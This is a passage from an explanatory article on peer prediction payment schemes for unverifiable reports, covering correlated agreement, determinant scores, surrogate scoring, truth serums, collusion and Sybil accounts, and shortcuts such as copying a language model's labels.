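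That factor depends only on Alice's strategy. She cannot raise her expected score by garbling her reports, whatever Bob does, so Kong concludes that honesty is a dominant strategy. But if Bob's reports are noise, her expected score is zero whatever she does. Swapping high and low also multiplies the determinant by −1, and squaring removes the sign. Someone who misreads the instructions and answers everything backwards therefore earns as much as a careful contributor, whereas correlated agreement would give her −0.3 per task.

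Kong's proof also needs several assumptions:

- The tasks look alike in advance and are independent of one another.
- Each contributor applies the same strategy to every task.
- Contributors receive the tasks in separate random orders and do not communicate.
- Honesty is strictly better than garbling only if the contributor has at least one honest peer whose signals are informative about hers. In technical terms, the determinant for the pair must not be zero.

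The assumption about strategies is questionable when people see a whole batch at once. A student with four essays to grade may decide in advance not to fail all of them. Frongillo (2026), in *Joint-task truthfulness of the DMI mechanism*, proves that honesty is still a best reply even when contributors can use strategies that consider all the tasks together, as long as their peers treat each task alike. Without that condition, honesty is no longer a dominant strategy. In Frongillo's example, two contributors always see the same signal, and high and low are equally likely. Honest reporting on four tasks earns each of them 1/4 on average. If both report high, low, high, low without looking, each always earns 1. Giving each contributor the tasks in a separate random order would disrupt a pattern based on position, but not one based on something visible in the tasks.

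Frongillo also mentions that the score is generally not truthful when signals are continuous but the form only accepts categories. This mismatch is probably common. For example, a grader may think an essay deserves 68% but have to choose between pass and merit.

### How many tasks a score needs

The determinant score needs at least two tasks for every possible answer, which means four for yes-or-no questions. Aznag and colleagues show that a buyer who knows nothing about how the signals are related needs at least this many. If the two contributors have three or fewer tasks in common, the only score that satisfies both conditions has an expected value of zero whatever anyone reports. With four or five common tasks and two possible answers, only the determinant score and its constant multiples work, but with six, other scores work too.

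The expected payment from $k$ report pairs is a polynomial of degree at most $k$ in the probabilities. It can never be negative, and it has to be zero whenever the reports are unrelated, which for two possible answers means whenever the determinant is zero. Such a polynomial must have the squared determinant as a factor. The squared determinant has degree four, so $k$ must be at least four.

Correlated agreement is consistent with this. It works with two tasks because the buyer supplies the missing information by knowing in advance which answers are positively correlated.

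Kong's original score depends on how the buyer happens to split the tasks. Aznag and colleagues remove this source of chance by averaging over the splits. For four tasks with two answers, their version needs only a short lookup table:

| Reports on the four tasks | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Two of one matching pair and two of the other (high–high twice, low–low twice) | 8/3 |
| Two of one conflicting pair and two of the other (high–low twice, low–high twice) | 8/3 |
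| Each of the four combinations once | −4/3 |
| Anything else | 0 |

In the balanced example, honest contributors average 0.36 under this table, with a standard deviation of about 1.02. They earn zero about 81% of the time. A buyer with only four tasks per contributor is therefore likely to get complaints from honest people who received nothing.

Kong (2026), in *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality*, extends these results to questions with more possible answers. Scoring five-star ratings requires at least ten tasks. If the two contributors have different numbers of possible answers, as when one gives stars and the other says yes or no, no score based on a fixed number of tasks can motivate the one with more options.

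The same paper gives an example in which the determinant score fails even though the signals are related. Suppose that the answers are good, bad and not sure, each equally common, and that "not sure" reveals nothing about what the peer will say. One row of the probability table is then the average of the other two, so the determinant is zero and everyone's expected payment is zero. With the same probabilities, plain correlated agreement would still pay honest contributors 0.11 per task. Adding a "not sure" option to a form can therefore remove the determinant score's incentive to report honestly.

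One way around these limits is to accept a weaker guarantee. Kong's four-task score works for any number of possible answers and deters relabelling one's own answers, reporting without looking, and mixtures of the two, but not every other kind of misreporting. Another way is to let the number of tasks vary. In one scheme by Aznag and colleagues, the contributor answers questions until she repeats her first answer. She earns 1 if the peer gave the same report on those two tasks, and loses 1 if the peer's first two reports match. With five possible answers, the scheme takes six tasks on average, and its score responds to any correlation between the signals. A faster version averages three tasks, but it sometimes pays more the longer the contributor takes to repeat herself, so she can raise her pay by stalling.

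### Treating the peer as a noisy answer key

If a correct answer exists but the buyer cannot see it, there is another option. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, treat a random peer's report as the correct answer with errors in it, and adjust the score to cancel the errors. Let $e_1$ be the probability that the peer reports 0 when the truth is 1, and $e_0$ the probability that the peer reports 1 when the truth is 0. Let $S(a,y)$ be the score the buyer would have given report $a$ if the truth had been known to be $y$. When the peer reports 1, the contributor receives

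$$\frac{(1-e_0)\,S(a,1)-e_1\,S(a,0)}{1-e_0-e_1}.$$

When the peer reports 0, the zeros and ones trade places in the numerator.

Suppose a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, and the peer's error rates are both 0.2. Matching the peer then earns $0.8/0.6\approx1.33$, and failing to match costs 0.33. A contributor with the right answer matches the peer 80% of the time and earns 1 on average, while one with the wrong answer matches 20% of the time and averages 0. The buyer therefore pays the same on average as if it had scored the answers against the truth.

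The buyer still has to find the error rates. Liu and Chen estimate them by giving each task to three contributors and counting how often one, two or three randomly chosen reports on a task are all 1. If the true answer is 1 on 60% of tasks and both error rates are 0.2, these frequencies are 0.56, 0.40 and 0.31. The buyer can use the three frequencies to solve for the two error rates and the share of tasks whose true answer is 1, but there are two solutions. The frequencies would be identical if the true answer were 1 on 40% of tasks and everyone swapped their answers. The buyer therefore needs to know which true answer is more common. If the two are equally common, the buyer can add some tasks with known answers to break the tie.

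If everyone always reports 1, the estimated error rates add up to 1 and the buyer pays nothing. If the sum is close to 1, the formula divides by a small number, which makes the payments very erratic.

With enough tasks and contributors overall, honesty is a dominant strategy for anyone who treats all tasks alike, and each contributor may need to do only one or two tasks. Liu and Chen tested the scores on seven sets of human judgements with known answers, and the scores ranked reports much as scoring against those answers did. The main weakness is probably the assumption that contributors' errors are independent given the true answer, because two people who make the same mistake for the same reason will look accurate.

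Two older alternatives are called truth serums. In the *Bayesian truth serum*, each contributor gives an answer and a forecast of everyone else's answers, and the forecasts replace the prior. It works for a single question, but Kong and Schoenebeck note that the original version needs very many contributors. The *peer truth serum* pays for matches in inverse proportion to how common the answer is, so matching on an answer that 10% of people give pays ten times as much as matching on one that everybody gives. It requires that, for each answer, a peer is most likely to give it when the contributor's own signal is the same.

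### Setting the size of the payment

A score of 0.3 has to be turned into money. Suppose that looking at a task properly costs a contributor 6 cents' worth of effort and that the buyer pays a fixed amount per point of correlated agreement. Looking raises her expected score from 0 to 0.3, so it is worth her while only if

$$\text{payment per point} > \frac{\text{cost of effort}}{\text{expected gain in score}} = \frac{0.06}{0.3} = 0.20 \text{ dollars}.$$

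At 20 cents per point of score, an honest contributor earns an average of 6 cents per task, which just covers the effort. But a single score can be −1, and most buyers cannot charge a worker 20 cents for an unlucky score. If the buyer adds a flat 20 cents per task so that nobody owes money, honest contributors cost an average of 26 cents per task, and contributors who don't look at the task still collect an average of 20. Averaging the score over many tasks before paying makes a negative total much less likely, so a smaller flat fee is usually enough.

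The payment also has to rise if some peers do not look. Let $q$ now be the probability that the randomly drawn peer reports noise. The contributor can gain only when the peer is informative, so the payment per point must exceed

$$\frac{0.06}{0.3\,(1-q)}.$$

The required payment is 40 cents when $q$ is one half and 2 dollars when $q$ is 0.9. If everybody else reports noise, no payment is large enough. Kong points out that this is why the determinant score makes honesty a dominant strategy but not effort.

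Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that full effort and honesty become essentially the only equilibrium if each task has any chance, however small, of having a trusted contributor who is right more than half the time. But if that chance is 1% and all the other peers report noise, the buyer would have to offer 20 dollars per point to make effort worthwhile when it costs a contributor 6 cents.

The gain also depends heavily on how accurate people are when they look. If contributors' errors are independent, an agreement rate of 0.8 means that each is right about 89% of the time. If they are right only 70% of the time, they agree on 58% of tasks, the gain shrinks to 0.08, and the minimum rises to 75 cents. Hard tasks therefore require larger payments, both because people are less accurate on them and because they usually take more effort.

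The payment per point must also be large enough to outweigh any outside reward for lying. At 20 cents per point, an honest report earns 12 cents more on average than its opposite (0.3 points against −0.3), so a bribe of 15 cents per report would be enough to make lying more profitable.

The determinant score rewards effort less evenly. If a contributor looks at each task with probability one half and guesses otherwise, the determinant halves and her expected score falls to a quarter. With the four-task lookup table, the buyer has to pay at least 67 cents per point to cover 24 cents of effort. At that rate, her effort costs her 12 cents and earns her 6. She would do better to look at every task or none, which is a problem if people tend to start out looking at only some of them.

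### Contributors who do not maximise expected pay

A contributor may prefer a strategy that lowers her average score if it makes a bonus more likely. Suppose that two people do two tasks each, that honest contributors agree 60% of the time, and that the buyer pays a bonus only for a perfect correlated-agreement score of 1. To get this score, the two must agree on each task, and their answer on the first task must differ from their answer on the second. An honest contributor achieves this with probability 0.18. One who reports high and then low without looking at the tasks achieves it with probability 0.25, although her average score is 0 instead of 0.1.

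Zhang, Pennock and colleagues therefore ask for a stronger property, *stochastic dominance*. If the peer is honest, an honest contributor must be at least as likely to reach any score threshold as one using any other strategy. Honesty is then best for anyone who prefers higher scores to lower ones, whatever they think about risk or bonuses. None of the existing scores they examined has this property without strong assumptions about the signals. The peer truth serum, for example, pays most for a match on the rarest answer, so a contributor maximises her chance of that payment by always giving that answer.

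A simple remedy is to turn the score into a lottery. If the score $s$ lies between −1 and 1, the buyer awards a fixed prize with probability $(1+s)/2$. Honest contributors in the balanced example win with probability 0.65, and those who don't look win with probability 0.5. Since contributors can only win or lose, they all want the highest chance of winning, which they get by maximizing their expected score.

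However, the lottery adds a lot of noise. The difference between 0.65 and 0.5 is only about a third of a standard deviation, so many people who did no work will do better than people who worked. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues reduce the noise by dividing the tasks into groups, holding a separate lottery for each group and averaging the results. With ten groups, the difference grows to about one standard deviation.

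They also propose a new score for yes-or-no questions, *enforced agreement*. The buyer fixes in advance how many of a contributor's reports will count as high. If she reports too many highs, the buyer switches randomly chosen ones to low, and if she reports too few, the buyer switches lows to high. The buyer then pays for agreement with the peer. Over-reporting the popular answer no longer helps, because the buyer randomly switches the excess reports back. With two positively correlated signals, this score has the stochastic dominance property. In most settings in their simulations, it also separated high effort from low effort better than the other scores with that property, even when the buyer just enforced an equal split. With more than two answers, the score loses this property, and the peer truth serum with grouped lotteries did best.

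Correlated agreement is a sensible default for a buyer who has yes-or-no tasks and knows that honest contributors tend to agree. It needs few tasks and pays for each bit of extra effort at the same rate. The determinant score makes more sense when the buyer does not know how the signals are related, and enforced agreement makes more sense when contributors work towards a bonus or a grade.

| Score | What the buyer needs | Minimum amount of data | What it guarantees for honesty |
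| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original 2005 method | The full prior | One task, two contributors | Equilibrium, but constant reports can pay more |
| Correlated agreement | Which answers go together | Two tasks, two contributors | Equilibrium; no other equilibrium pays more, and not looking pays less |
| Correlated agreement with estimated correlations | Nothing in advance | Many tasks | The same, approximately |
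| Shannon mutual information | Nothing in advance | Unlimited tasks for an exact guarantee | Dominant strategy in the limit |
| Determinant score | The same set of answers for both contributors | Two tasks per possible answer | Dominant strategy if everyone treats all tasks alike; relabelling ties |
| Surrogate scoring | Which of two true answers is more common | Many tasks, three contributors on each | Dominant strategy if contributors treat all tasks alike and their errors are independent |
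| Bayesian truth serum | A forecast from each contributor | One task, very many contributors | Equilibrium; no other equilibrium pays more |
| Peer truth serum | How common each answer is | One task, two contributors | Equilibrium if each answer is most likely from a peer with the same signal |
| Correlated agreement with lotteries | Which answers go together | Two tasks per lottery | Equilibrium for anyone who prefers higher scores |
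| Enforced agreement | Two positively correlated answers | Several tasks, two contributors | Equilibrium for anyone who prefers higher scores |

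## Groups that agree in advance on what to report

In an equilibrium, nobody gains by deviating alone, but the members of a group may gain by changing their reports together. Drawing peers at random weakens small groups, but large ones can still profit from the plumber's payments. A buyer who expects large groups has to change the payments, and how well that works depends on what the group can do.

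### Kinds of coalition

Jurca and Faltings classify coalitions by their size, by whether members can follow different strategies, and by whether they can pay one another. A shared strategy is easy to organise, since a blogger could tell all their readers in a public post to report negative without knowing who they are. If members follow different strategies, an organiser has to know each of them, which leaves a trace. Side payments let a group compensate members who lose out, but small transfers are expensive, and nobody can transfer points such as Slashdot's karma. A single owner of many accounts doesn't need side payments, because they keep the total anyway.

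The table shows the best a buyer can hope for in each case, assuming that everyone outside the coalition is honest:

| Who colludes | Same strategy, no side payments | Different strategies, no side payments | Different strategies, side payments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone | Honesty is the only equilibrium with a shared strategy | Some lying equilibrium always exists, but honesty can pay better | No protection |
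| Some contributors | Honesty is the only equilibrium with a shared strategy (in every simulated case) | Honesty is usually possible as a dominant strategy for up to half | The group earns most by reporting its true totals |

No scoring method works in the top right cell, because a group that includes everyone and shares its earnings will choose whichever reports pay the most, regardless of what its members saw.

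### Scoring against several reports

Under any payment rule that rewards honesty, a negative report must pay more than a positive one for some number of positive reports among the peers, and a positive report must pay more for some higher number. With a single peer, that number can only be zero or one, so a negative report must pay more when the peer reports negative, and a positive report must pay more when the peer reports positive. Every such rule therefore has an equilibrium in which everyone always reports negative and another in which everyone always reports positive.

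Adding peers does not by itself prevent collusion. Jurca and Faltings derive the cheapest payments that make honesty worth at least a dollar more than lying, and these payments reward only unanimous agreement. With four of the plumber's customers, each earns $3.27 if all report negative and $1.55 if all report positive. Honest customers average $1.15, so all four would earn far more by always reporting negative.

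With several peers, however, the buyer can reward something other than unanimity. To break up an agreement to report negative, the buyer must pay more for a positive report than for a negative one when all the peers report negative. The reverse must hold when all the peers report positive. The two rewards for honesty must then go at two different numbers of positive peer reports between none and all. This requires at least three peers, and so at least four contributors.

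Jurca and Faltings calculate these payments for the plumber, in dollars:

| Report | No peer positive | One positive | Two positive | Three positive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Negative | 0 | 12.37 | 0 | tiny amount |
| Positive | tiny amount | 0 | 6.29 | 0 |

A report earns money when exactly one peer disagrees with it. If everyone always reports negative, nobody earns anything, and anyone can earn a tiny amount by switching to positive. Honest customers earn about 1.82 dollars on average, compared with 1.40 when each report is scored against a single peer. The same pattern works for larger numbers of contributors.

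A cheaper option is to leave the constant equilibria in place but make them pay slightly less than honesty:

| Report | No peer positive | One positive | Two positive | Three positive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Negative | 1.30 | 4.52 | 0 | 0 |
| Positive | 0 | 0 | 1.26 | 1.30 |

Honest customers now earn just over 1.30 dollars on average, less than the buyer paid with a single peer. Jurca and Faltings find that, in general, the buyer can pay less with more reports because it can target the payments better.

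If all four customers swapped positive and negative reports, they would average 2.55 dollars under the first table and 1.69 under the second, well above what they would earn by reporting honestly. The swap is unstable only because a customer who had bad service earns very slightly more by reporting it truthfully when the others swap. The calculation minimises cost, so it leaves this advantage close to zero. A buyer who uses the method should probably require a larger one.

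### When everyone is in the group

So far, all members of the group have followed the same strategy. If an organiser can assign them different roles, no payment rule makes honesty the only equilibrium.

The proof builds a lying equilibrium step by step. Honesty requires that, for some number $n$ of positive peers, a positive report pays more than a negative one. The proof starts with $n+1$ contributors who always report positive, while the rest always report negative. Each positive reporter has $n$ positive peers, so she has no reason to switch. If a negative reporter would rather report positive, she switches. There are now $n+2$ positive reporters, each with $n+1$ positive peers. None of them wants to switch back, because the last contributor to switch also had $n+1$ positive peers and preferred to report positive. This step repeats until nobody wants to switch or everyone reports positive.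 Either way, the result is an equilibrium in which contributors ignore their signals.

Under the first table, for example, three customers can always report negative while the fourth always reports positive. The three earn $12.37 each. The fourth earns the tiny amount, but she would earn nothing if she switched to negative.

The buyer can break this arrangement by moving the tiny payments to the unanimous cases. The fourth customer then prefers to report negative as well, so everyone receives almost nothing. Jurca and Faltings show that with four contributors, the only equilibria without randomisation are then honest reporting and the two in which everyone always gives the same report, both of which pay almost nothing.

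Side payments would undo this. The four customers could earn about $37 in total by assigning roles, compared with about $7 by reporting honestly, so the three winners could easily pay the fourth to stay.

If contributors share their signals before reporting, no payment rule can make honesty strictly better than lying. Each contributor then knows what honest peers will report, which sealing the reports is meant to prevent.

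### When some contributors stay honest

A rule that copes with a coalition of everyone can still fail against a smaller one. Suppose that three of the four customers always report negative and the fourth is honest. The payments reward disagreement, so whenever the honest customer reports positive, each of the three has exactly one positive peer and earns 12.37 dollars. Each averages 9.28 dollars, and a member who reported positive instead would earn almost nothing.

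This contradicts Jurca and Faltings's claim that honesty is the only equilibrium for three colluders facing one honest customer. They derive this by eliminating the equilibria in which all four collude. But the honest customer reports truthfully whether or not that is her best reply, so an arrangement can be stable for the three colluders without being an equilibrium for all four.

A stronger requirement avoids the problem: honesty must be best for each colluder whatever the other colluders report. For two colluders among four customers, Jurca and Faltings give these payments:

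| Report | No peer positive | One positive | Two positive | Three positive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Negative | 1.575 | 3.575 | 0 | 0 |
| Positive | 0 | 0 | 2.203 | 0.943 |

Suppose Alice is one of the two colluders and had good service. If her partner reports negative, she expects 1.72 dollars for a positive report and 0.72 for a negative one. If her partner reports positive, she expects 1.14 dollars for a positive report and 0.14 for a negative one. If she had bad service, she also expects a dollar more for reporting honestly. Honest customers receive 1.25 dollars on average, only about 9% more than under the cheapest four-report payments, which offer no protection against collusion.

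This cannot work once colluders make up more than half of the contributors, because the other colluders can then hide the difference between what honest customers report after good service and after bad.

In one example, Alice colludes with two other customers, and a fourth customer reports honestly. The honest customer reports positive with probability 0.87 if Alice had good service and 0.39 if she had bad service. The other two colluders together submit one positive report with probability 0.39 if Alice had good service and 0.87 if she had bad service, and otherwise they submit none. In both cases, one possible positive report has probability 0.87 and the other 0.39, so Alice faces the same odds for the number of positive reports among her peers. The same report is therefore best for her in both cases, and honesty cannot be strictly best in each.

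In general, the trick requires each colluder to have at least as many fellow colluders as honest peers, so the coalition must include more than half of the contributors. A coalition of exactly half can still be manageable, as the payments for two colluders out of four show.

Jurca and Faltings measured the cost of this protection on 5,000 randomly generated problems with between 2 and 20 levels of quality. They calculated payments for 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 contributors and compared them with the cheapest payments that encourage honesty without this protection. Protection added almost nothing to the cost when fewer than a third of contributors colluded. Above a third, the cost rose so steeply that most of the payment schemes became impractical.

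Suitable payments existed for the largest coalition the theorem allows in 99.98% of the problems with 5 contributors and 96.3% of those with 25. In a few problems, the payments protected against only much smaller coalitions. Protecting against a fixed number of colluders became cheaper as the number of contributors grew, so recruiting more honest contributors helps here, as it does in the random draw.

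The one-third figure is an average over made-up problems, so a real buyer should repeat the calculation with her own numbers. She could also accept a weaker guarantee than making honesty the dominant strategy. In a comparison on 100 problems, making honesty the only equilibrium, or just the one that pays contributors the most, cost less and covered larger coalitions. But the calculation was much harder, and the software could not handle more than 15 contributors.

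Changing only the scoring rule, while still comparing reports one peer at a time, has much less effect. In the example by Han and colleagues, switching from the quadratic to the logarithmic rule raises the number of members a coalition needs from 28 to 29 out of 100. The members' criterion for joining matters more. The coalition needs 28 members if they join when they gain on average, before seeing their signals, but 45 if they join only when they would not lose whichever signal they received.

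### One owner with many accounts

Someone who owns many accounts cares only about their total earnings and knows what each account has observed before any of them reports. In theory, one honest report from someone else is enough to deter her from misreporting, even if she controls all the other accounts.

Jurca and Faltings treat the number of positive reports from the owner's accounts as a forecast of the outsider's report. They score this forecast with a proper scoring rule and divide the score into payments for the individual reports. The owner then earns most by reporting the true number of good experiences. Reports from individual accounts may still be false, but the buyer gets the right total. The buyer does not have to know which report came from the outsider, because the payments depend only on how many reports are positive.

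The difficulty is how large the payments must be. Suppose the owner controls five of six accounts. If all five had good service from the plumber, an outside customer will have good service with probability 0.9000. If only four did, the probability is 0.8988. These forecasts are so close that the outsider's report hardly distinguishes them. For the owner to expect a dollar more from reporting the correct total in both cases, the outsider's report must change the difference between the payments for reporting five and reporting four by $2/0.0012$, or about 1,660 dollars.

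In the simulations, the cost rose exponentially once one owner controlled more than half of the accounts. It was also significantly higher than for separate colluders who could not pay one another.

The calculation also assumes that each account has a real experience to report. Someone who invents fourteen customers has at most one experience, so she has no true total to report. The buyer can't always detect this by looking for duplicates. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) points out that identical reports can come from independent observations, while very different ones can be reworked versions of a single observation, and proves that no method can always distinguish these cases using only the reports. A buyer who worries about fake accounts therefore needs other evidence, such as proof of purchase.

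### Swapping the names of the answers

The payments so far require the buyer to know the prior. Kong and Schoenebeck prove that if she doesn't, no payment rule can make truth-telling earn strictly more than a relabelling in every situation.

Suppose two cities have exactly opposite shares of good and bad plumbing work. In the first, most of the work is good and customers report honestly. In the second, most of it is bad and all the customers swap "good" and "bad" in their reports. The buyer receives the same pattern of reports from both cities, and customers in both have the same beliefs about what others will report. Any payment rule that does not use the prior must therefore pay the same in both.

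Now suppose that honesty always paid strictly more than swapping. Write $H_1$ and $S_1$ for what customers in the first city earn by honesty and by swapping, and $H_2$ and $S_2$ for the second city. Because of the mirror image, $S_1 = H_2$ and $S_2 = H_1$. This gives

$$H_1 > S_1 = H_2 > S_2 = H_1,$$

which is impossible. In at least one of the cities, swapping must pay at least as well as honesty. With more than two answers, the same argument runs through a longer chain of relabelled cities that eventually returns to the first.

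As with surrogate scoring, it helps to know which answer is more common or to have a few jobs with known answers. Asking contributors for forecasts as well as answers does not help, because they can relabel the forecasts too.

Kong and Schoenebeck regard relabelling as unnatural and risky because it takes extreme coordination. How risky it is depends on the score. In the balanced example of correlated agreement, where honest contributors earn 0.3 points per task, a member of a swapping group earns

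$$0.3q - 0.3(1-q),$$

where $q$ is the coalition share. With a share of 0.6, that is only 0.06 points. The swap falls apart if the share is below one half, and it matches universal honesty only if everyone takes part. A group would therefore need some outside reason to attempt it, such as a wish to ruin a competitor's ratings. The determinant score, which pays the same for swapped answers, offers no such protection.

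### Making honesty the best-paid equilibrium

A buyer who cannot remove the bad equilibria can try to make them less attractive. Contributors choosing between equilibria would presumably settle on the one that pays them all the most. Game theorists call an equilibrium that stands out in this way *focal*.

Kong and colleagues make honesty the highest-paying equilibrium for questions with two answers when the buyer knows the prior and one answer is more common than the other. They first choose the scoring rule so that honesty pays more than any other equilibrium in which reports carry information. They then adjust the payments slightly so that honesty also pays more than the uninformative equilibria. The result covers contributors who randomise, a case Jurca and Faltings had left open.

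A payment that depends only on other people's reports changes how much each equilibrium pays without changing anybody's incentives. Suppose that 20 customers rate the plumber under the original single-peer payments, and the buyer adds a bonus of 1.50 dollars for each customer whenever the other 19 are not unanimous. Honest customers receive the bonus about 88% of the time, which raises their average payment from 1.40 to 2.73 dollars. If everyone always reports negative, the other 19 are always unanimous, so nobody receives the bonus and each customer still earns 2.62 dollars. Honesty now pays more than either constant equilibrium, but the buyer's costs have almost doubled.

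Kong and Schoenebeck use the same tool when the buyer does not know the prior, in what they call the *Disagreement Mechanism*. Each contributor submits an answer and a forecast of the others' answers. The payments then have three parts:

1. The buyer scores each forecast against a random peer's answer and deducts points if the two gave the same answer but different forecasts. This makes honesty an equilibrium.
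2. The buyer splits the contributors into two groups, compares people only within their own group, and charges each group for the other's payments. The payments now add up to zero, so no equilibrium lets everyone gain at once.
3. Each contributor receives an extra payment based on two other people. It is positive if they gave different answers with different forecasts, and negative if they gave the same answer with different forecasts.

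If everyone reports "high", all the forecasts are the same and the extra payment is zero. Honest contributors with different signals have different forecasts, so they earn more. Garbling the answers lowers the payment because it brings the forecasts closer together.

Truth-telling then earns as much as any relabelling and strictly more than any other equilibrium in which everyone uses the same strategy. Contributors can still earn more by using different strategies from one another. If there are exactly as many contributors as possible answers, each can always give an answer that no one else gives, and their forecasts then differ more than honest forecasts would.

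Kong and Schoenebeck show that the gain from such schemes shrinks as the number of contributors grows, but their bound is loose. For two answers and $n$ contributors, it is about $11.3/\sqrt{n}$. With 100 contributors the bound is 1.13, although according to the paper the reward for differing forecasts never exceeds 1. Lowering the bound to 0.11 takes 10,000 contributors.

Other guarantees, as stated, allow ties with honest reporting. For example, *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) proves only that, under its method for scoring language models, no equilibrium gives a participant a higher score than honest reporting does.

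A buyer can also balance the budget under other scores, but a smaller group may still profit at the expense of the rest, as with the plumber's payments.

### What the buyer has to know

Most of these defences need information that a buyer may not have, starting with the prior. The payments for two colluders among four assume that customers think 80% of plumbers are good. If they actually think 95% are, a customer who had bad service expects about 0.73 dollars for reporting it and 0.88 dollars for falsely reporting good service, even if everyone else is honest. The protection against collusion then fails, because customers have a reason to lie even when acting alone.

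The buyer also has to guess the size of the coalition. A rule designed for an owner of five accounts may not deter an owner of three, who has seen less and is less sure what the outsiders will report. Jurca and Faltings expect the rule to deter her in practice, since she knows that lying would not be profitable if she had more information. This is not very convincing, because she has to decide with the information she has. It would be safer to check the payments against every coalition size up to the largest the buyer fears.

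Finally, Jurca and Faltings consider only contributors who do not randomise. Their first table is meant to make honesty the only equilibrium in which everyone uses the same strategy, but randomising allows another. If all four customers ignore the service they received and report positive with probability 0.66, positive and negative reports pay the same on average, so nobody gains by doing anything else. Each customer then earns about 2.80 dollars, compared with 1.82 for honesty, and a blog post would be enough to coordinate them. Under the cheaper second table, the corresponding equilibrium pays about 0.97 dollars, less than the 1.30 that honest customers earn.

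## Reports that agree without being informative

Choosing peers at random can break up private arrangements between contributors, but everyone who works on a task still sees the same task. Two students who have never met can both give an essay a good grade because it is long, so their grades match even though neither student read it.

### What agreement payments bring out

Waggoner and Chen (2013), in *Information Elicitation Sans Verification*, analysed what two people report when their pay depends only on how closely their reports match. They found that such payments elicit common knowledge, meaning what both people know, both know that the other knows, and so on without end. If each person reports the best answer given common knowledge alone, their reports always match, so neither gains by deviating. That answer can be true but less specific than what the better-informed person could have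 said, as when both report "lynx" for an Iberian lynx.

Contributors can also end up with a worse answer than the one that common knowledge supports. In an example adapted from Waggoner and Chen, Ann and Bob inspect a machine part and earn a dollar if they agree on whether it is sound. Of all parts, 40% are sound, 35% have a fine crack and 25% have a wide one. Ann's instrument detects any crack but not its width, and Bob can see only wide cracks.

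1. When Bob sees no crack, the part is sound with probability 0.40/0.75, or about 0.53, so he reports "sound".
2. When Ann detects a crack, Bob has missed it with probability 0.35/0.60, or about 0.58. She expects him to report "sound", so she does too.
3. Bob now expects "sound" from Ann every time, so he reports it even when he sees a wide crack.

The buyer hears that every part is sound, although 60% are cracked and Ann knows which.

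A better payment formula helps only if other contributors know something related to what the contributor being paid knows. Waggoner and Chen prove that no payment rule makes honesty strictly best in every situation unless the payments depend on how the contributors' information is related. They imagine an expert among people who know nothing about the matter. The others report the same thing whatever the expert observed, so the report that pays her most after one observation also pays her most after any other. Even a buyer who knows the prior cannot make honesty strictly best for her, because stochastic relevance fails.

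### A shortcut that pays better than the work

Correlated agreement, which subtracts the agreement expected between answers to unrelated tasks, gives no points to contributors who always give the same answer. But it can give high scores to contributors whose answers follow a visible feature of the task. The figures below are a new calculation for the balanced example, in which honest contributors agree on 80% of tasks and score 0.3 points.

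Suppose half of the essays are long and length is unrelated to quality. Two graders who call long essays good and short ones poor agree on every shared essay and on half of the pairs of different essays, so each earns $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$ points. If one grader follows length and the other grades honestly, neither earns anything.

Let $q$ be the probability that a grader's randomly drawn peer follows length. Following length earns $0.5q$, and honesty earns $0.3(1-q)$, so following length is the best reply once $q$ exceeds $0.3/0.8 = 0.375$. Followers earn more than they would under universal honesty once $q$ exceeds $0.3/0.5 = 0.6$. Among 100 contributors, the first threshold requires 39 followers, including the grader, and the second requires 61.

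These thresholds ignore the effort that the shortcut saves. If the effort of reading an essay is equivalent to losing 6 cents and the buyer pays 40 cents per point, the thresholds fall to 0.19 and 0.30. Paying more per point raises them, but never above 0.375 and 0.6.

The determinant score is more vulnerable. On four tasks, graders who follow the lookup table average 1 point and honest graders average 0.36, which puts the thresholds at 0.26 and 0.36. Shuffling the tasks would disrupt the pattern in Frongillo's example, but it does not help here.

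Most real shortcuts carry some information about the truth, which can make them harder to deter. Kong and Schoenebeck (2018), in *Eliciting Expertise without Verification*, give an example in which graders judge an essay's quality correctly 70% of the time, its writing style 90% of the time and its length always. Quality and style go together in 80% of essays. These probabilities imply the following scores under correlated agreement:

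| Both graders report | Effort for most graders | Agreement on the same essay | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quality | 10 | 58% | 0.08 |
| Writing style | 4 | 82% | 0.32 |
| Length | 1 | 100% | 0.50 |

In this example, honesty is not even an equilibrium. If all the other graders report quality honestly, a grader earns 0.08 points for doing the same but about 0.10 for reporting style, because her impression of the style predicts a peer's verdict on quality better than her own noisy verdict does. The usual proofs do not cover this case because they assume that the signal contains everything a contributor knows about the task, as Zhang and Schoenebeck (2023) note in *Multitask Peer Prediction With Task-dependent Strategies*.

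### Paying for what the shortcut leaves out

A buyer who can observe the shortcut can remove the reward for using it by comparing each long essay only with other long essays when calculating the subtracted term. Graders who follow length then agree on different essays as often as on the same one and earn $1 - 1 = 0$, while honest graders still earn $0.8 - 0.5 = 0.3$.

Zhang, Pang and colleagues designed this version of correlated agreement for crowd workers who copy their answers from a language model. The buyer has a model label the tasks, then subtracts the agreement between tasks that the model labelled the same. When workers copy some answers and do honest work on the rest, the method requires human answers to correlate more strongly with each other than copied answers do, after accounting for the model's labels. This condition held on two sets of subjective judgements when the buyer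 used the same model as the workers who copied.

A worker who does the task and then blends her own judgement with the model's is harder to deter. The proof for such cases requires the buyer's labels to account for almost all of the correlation between different workers' copies, but in the data some correlation usually remained. Zhang, Pang and colleagues conclude that catching every kind of cheating may take a lot of checking against ground truth.

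When the buyer cannot observe the shortcut, Kong and Schoenebeck suggest asking graders for it. Graders report their verdict on quality and can add the verdict they would have given from style or length alone. The buyer then pays more for the information the careful verdict adds. This assumes that people who did the work know what less careful people would say. For example, someone who has looked up which US state is closest to Africa knows that it is Maine and that most people would guess Florida.

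*Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to written reviews. A review's score depends on how much better a language model can predict a second review after reading the first than after reading only a synopsis, such as the paper's abstract. A review that paraphrases the abstract therefore scores low. On reviews from the machine-learning conference ICLR, human reviews scored higher than GPT-4's, which scored higher than GPT-3.5's. Accounting for the abstract increased the penalty for machine-written reviews. Both GPT models are long out of date, so the ranking may not hold for current models.

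### The case for plain spot checks

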